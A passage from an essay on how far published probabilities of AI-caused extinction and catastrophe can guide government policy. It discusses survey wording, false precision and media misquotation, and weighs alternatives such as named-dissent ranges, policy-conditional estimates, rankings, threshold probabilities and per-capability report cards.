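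A headline saying that the median had doubled in a year would be accurate but might exaggerate the change. People often answer such questions in round numbers, so a modest shift among those near the middle can move the median from 5% to 10%. The mean rose by only about two percentage points. The answers were also 21 months old when they were published, and views may have changed again by then.

The question has no deadline and combines extinction with a loss of human power that everyone might survive, so the median answer is not an integrated estimate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 round, reports that between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction, depending on how the researchers asked.

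Wording had an even larger effect on questions about timing. In the latest round, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042. When the question was about when every occupation could be automated, the date was 2098. If machines could do every task better, few occupations should take another 56 years to automate. The definitions were not identical, but Portfolio reports that the researchers themselves don't know why the difference is so large.

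Survey estimates also depend on who replies. Researchers at frontier AI companies are probably underrepresented because those companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts drew its list. Nobody knows how the 90% of invited researchers who did not reply would have answered. Before a public event at Harvard University, audience members gave a mean answer of 50.5% to a slightly different version of the extinction question. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* attributes the difference from the researchers' answers partly to the audience having chosen to attend.

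The answer to a well-worded question can still be misreported. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a standing group of experts called LEAP. One question asked members to predict what share of them would say in 2030 that a scenario of rapid AI progress best matched events. The average prediction was 23%. According to a comment on the institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the institute first reported this as a 23% probability of rapid progress, then corrected the wording after criticism. These are very different claims, because if every member were certain that 23% of the group would choose the rapid scenario, they would all see no chance of a majority choosing it.

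*Θα πεθάνουμε όλοι από την τεχνητή νοημοσύνη;*, Insider.gr's Greek report of a Bloomberg article, says that in late spring 2026 the institute asked about the probability of an AI catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population. The 2022 tournament used almost the same threshold, so comparing the results can show how opinion has changed. Bloomberg concluded that AI will "probably not" kill everyone, but that the odds remain worrying.

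### Nothing to check the number against

In *AI Existential Risk Probabilities Are Too Unreliable to Inform Policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that governments should not base decisions on estimates of the probability that AI will cause human extinction. An insurer can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, and an astronomer can calculate the risk from an asteroid using the laws of motion. There is no comparable record or theory for extinction caused by AI, so they consider the published probabilities guesses, even though they look like measurements.

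The experts' answers support much of this. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists estimates by well-known figures, ranging from below 0.01% for Yann LeCun to 99.9% for Roman Yampolskiy, both computer scientists, although those listed do not all mean the same thing by "doom". It gives 20% for Yoshua Bengio, whose *International AI Safety Report* contains no such probability. Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?* reports that in the December 2024 survey, a quarter of researchers gave 1% or less and another quarter gave 25% or more. It concludes that people outside the field can't rely on an expert consensus because there isn't one.

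Officials will guess the odds if experts don't supply them, as Schneider warned about climate change. Suppose a safety measure costs $1 billion a year and would halve the annual chance of a $1 trillion disaster. On average, it pays for itself if the chance without the measure is above 0.2% a year. A finance minister who rejects it as too expensive is acting as if the chance were lower, and others can't easily challenge that guess because it isn't written down.

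This reply shows that governments need probabilities, but not that the available ones are reliable. It is strongest for common harms such as ransomware and weakest for extinction, so a body could reasonably publish a number for common harms and only describe the disagreement about extinction.

### False precision

The decimal places in "2.13%" suggest knowledge that nobody has, and a large sample can give the same false impression. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports how 241 language models from 33 developers answered the AI Impacts question. The median answer was 10.0%, and the middle 90% of answers lay between 3.5% and 15.8%, a narrower range than the middle half of human researchers' answers in December 2024. The models' agreement is weak evidence about the danger because they have probably learned from many of the same texts,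 including articles about earlier surveys.

Rounding and publishing a range can reduce this problem but can't remove it, because readers tend to remember the middle figure. The best argument for accepting some false precision is that events can show numerical forecasts to be wrong, as Murray and colleagues argue. The institute could discover how far its forecasters had underestimated AI progress only because they had given percentages. Similarly, critics noticed the mistake in the LEAP report because the report contained a specific percentage with a specific meaning.

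### Political use

Published numbers also change as people repeat them. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote that he saw a greater than 10% chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade. The Los Angeles Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) quotes him correctly in its text, but its summary attributes the estimate to "AI safety researchers at Anthropic" and shortens the period by about six years, to "this decade". Its headline gives no timeframe. The computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton also used the figure as a reference point that week, telling the BBC that nobody knows how to estimate the probability but that 10% within a decade did not seem unreasonable, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026).

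An official number would carry more authority and attract more misuse, since opponents of regulation could quote the low end of a range and campaigners the high end. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* criticizes the framing of the AI Impacts question and reports some critics' complaint that speculation about extinction distracts from present harms, such as discrimination and loss of privacy.

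These are real drawbacks, but Hubinger's estimate shows that politicians and journalists will use unofficial numbers if there are no official ones. An official estimate would at least come with a definition, a date and a list of the people who disagreed. It could also cover present harms with the same method, which would address part of the critics' complaint.

Numbers also make it possible to compare risks, provided that the same people estimate them all using the same definitions. Superforecasters in the tournament put the chance of a catastrophe by 2100 at 4% for nuclear weapons and 2.13% for AI, but the chance of extinction at 0.074% for nuclear weapons and 0.38% for AI. Words such as "serious" and "grave" would have hidden this change in ranking. A government that wants to protect cities could therefore set different priorities from one that is mainly worried about human survival, even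 if both used the same estimates.

### Ranges with named dissent

In *Keep It Complex* (2010), science policy researcher Andy Stirling argued that experts should give governments plural and conditional advice instead of a single definitive answer. Several forms of such advice would still contain numbers.

One option is a statement of each side's estimate and reasons, like the one the UN panel's members could approve, but signed by those who can safely give their names. The follow-up study shows why this can be better than pooling the estimates. The average of the sceptics' 0.12% and the concerned group's 20% is about 10%, and the geometric mean of odds gives about 1.7%, but neither figure represents either group's view. It is more informative to say that the groups mainly disagree about how quickly AI will take control and how society will respond.

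This form is useful to a government deciding which research to fund, because it shows which uncertainties matter. It is also useful to emergency planners, who have to prepare for plausible disasters even if most experts think them unlikely. It is much less useful to an official who needs a quick yes or no.

### Probabilities that depend on policy

A legislator choosing between laws would be well served by a separate risk estimate for each one. A single figure can mislead, because some forecasters who give low estimates probably expect governments to restrict AI. If so, as a reader noted in a comment on Hanania's essay, their estimates are not an argument against restrictions.

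*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* comes closest to this form. Its experts estimated the probability that each risk would cause a catastrophe by 2030, for example more than a million deaths. If business continued as usual, they judged that 18 of the 24 risks had a more than 10% chance of doing so. If governments and companies adopted pragmatic safety measures, only five did:

- dangerous capabilities of AI systems
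- weapons and cyberattacks
- environmental harm
- inequality and unemployment
- the centralization of power

The difference suggests that the experts thought such measures would help a great deal, but a legislator can't use it to choose between measures, because the experts judged the whole package at once. A body could ask about one law at a time. According to Digital Watch's summary of a February 2026 session, Bengio proposed something similar for the *International AI Safety Report*, a section that would set out policy options and their likely consequences without recommending any.

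### Rankings of measures

Superforecasters and experts in the tournament agreed more about priorities than about probabilities. In surveys before and after it, participants divided an extra $10,000, and then the time of 100 new researchers, among several threats to humanity. Hadshar reports that both groups gave AI the largest share, even though their median estimates for extinction differed by a factor of eight. They disagreed only on how to divide $50 billion in a hypothetical world that spent nothing on any of the threats. After the tournament, superforecasters ranked nuclear weapons first and AI second in that scenario.

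A ranking like this is enough for a research funder with a fixed budget. A body could publish one without settling on a probability if it first checked that the order is the same in all its risk models. But a finance ministry couldn't use a ranking to decide how large the budget should be, because even the best measure on the list may not be worth its cost.

### The chance of crossing a threshold

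Some decisions depend on a fixed limit. For example, a law might ban the release of a system if it creates an annual risk above 1 in 1,000 of an attack that kills more than 50 people. The regulator then needs to know only whether the risk is above the limit. If 12 of 40 plausible versions of a risk model estimate a risk above the limit, the body could report a 30% chance that the system breaks the rule. A cautious regulator might refuse permission on that basis, even if the model's best estimate were 1 in 2,000, which would look safe on its own.

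The same idea can summarise a survey. Portfolio reports that in the latest AI Impacts round, 51% of researchers gave the worst outcomes at least a 10% chance across three versions of the question, and 26% gave them at least 25%. A government that had decided to act at 10% would know that about half of the respondents thought the risk was at least that high. Unlike a mean, this kind of figure hardly depends on a few very high answers.

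Estimates of catastrophic risk depend on the threshold for how many deaths count as a catastrophe. Superforecasters in the tournament gave an AI catastrophe by 2030 a 0.01% chance, while experts in the survey of 24 risks gave most of them more than 10% over almost the same period. The two groups may disagree less than this suggests, because the tournament's catastrophe would kill about 800 million people, 800 times the survey's minimum. Governments have to choose the threshold, as they did in the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, which Jackson and colleagues cite as cases where states decided that some risks were intolerable instead of trying to manage them.

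### A separate assessment for each capability

AI systems can be extremely good at one task and poor at another that looks easier. Bengio therefore argued at the February session for assessing the risk of each capability separately, according to Digital Watch. A single grade for a whole system would average a dangerous skill in hacking with a harmless weakness in planning.

Jackson and colleagues describe a framework by Wisakanto and colleagues in which, roughly, assessors trace how each capability could lead to harm and assign a risk band instead of an exact probability. They record their assumptions and collect the results in a report card. Bands avoid some false precision, although two similar risks can fall on opposite sides of a boundary and look quite different.

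This form would be most useful to developers and testing institutes, which have to decide what to restrict before a release. If the report card showed a high risk from hacking and low risks elsewhere, a company could limit the hacking tools to vetted customers and release the rest. It would help a prime minister less, because separate bands don't show how likely a disaster is when one system has several of the abilities at once.
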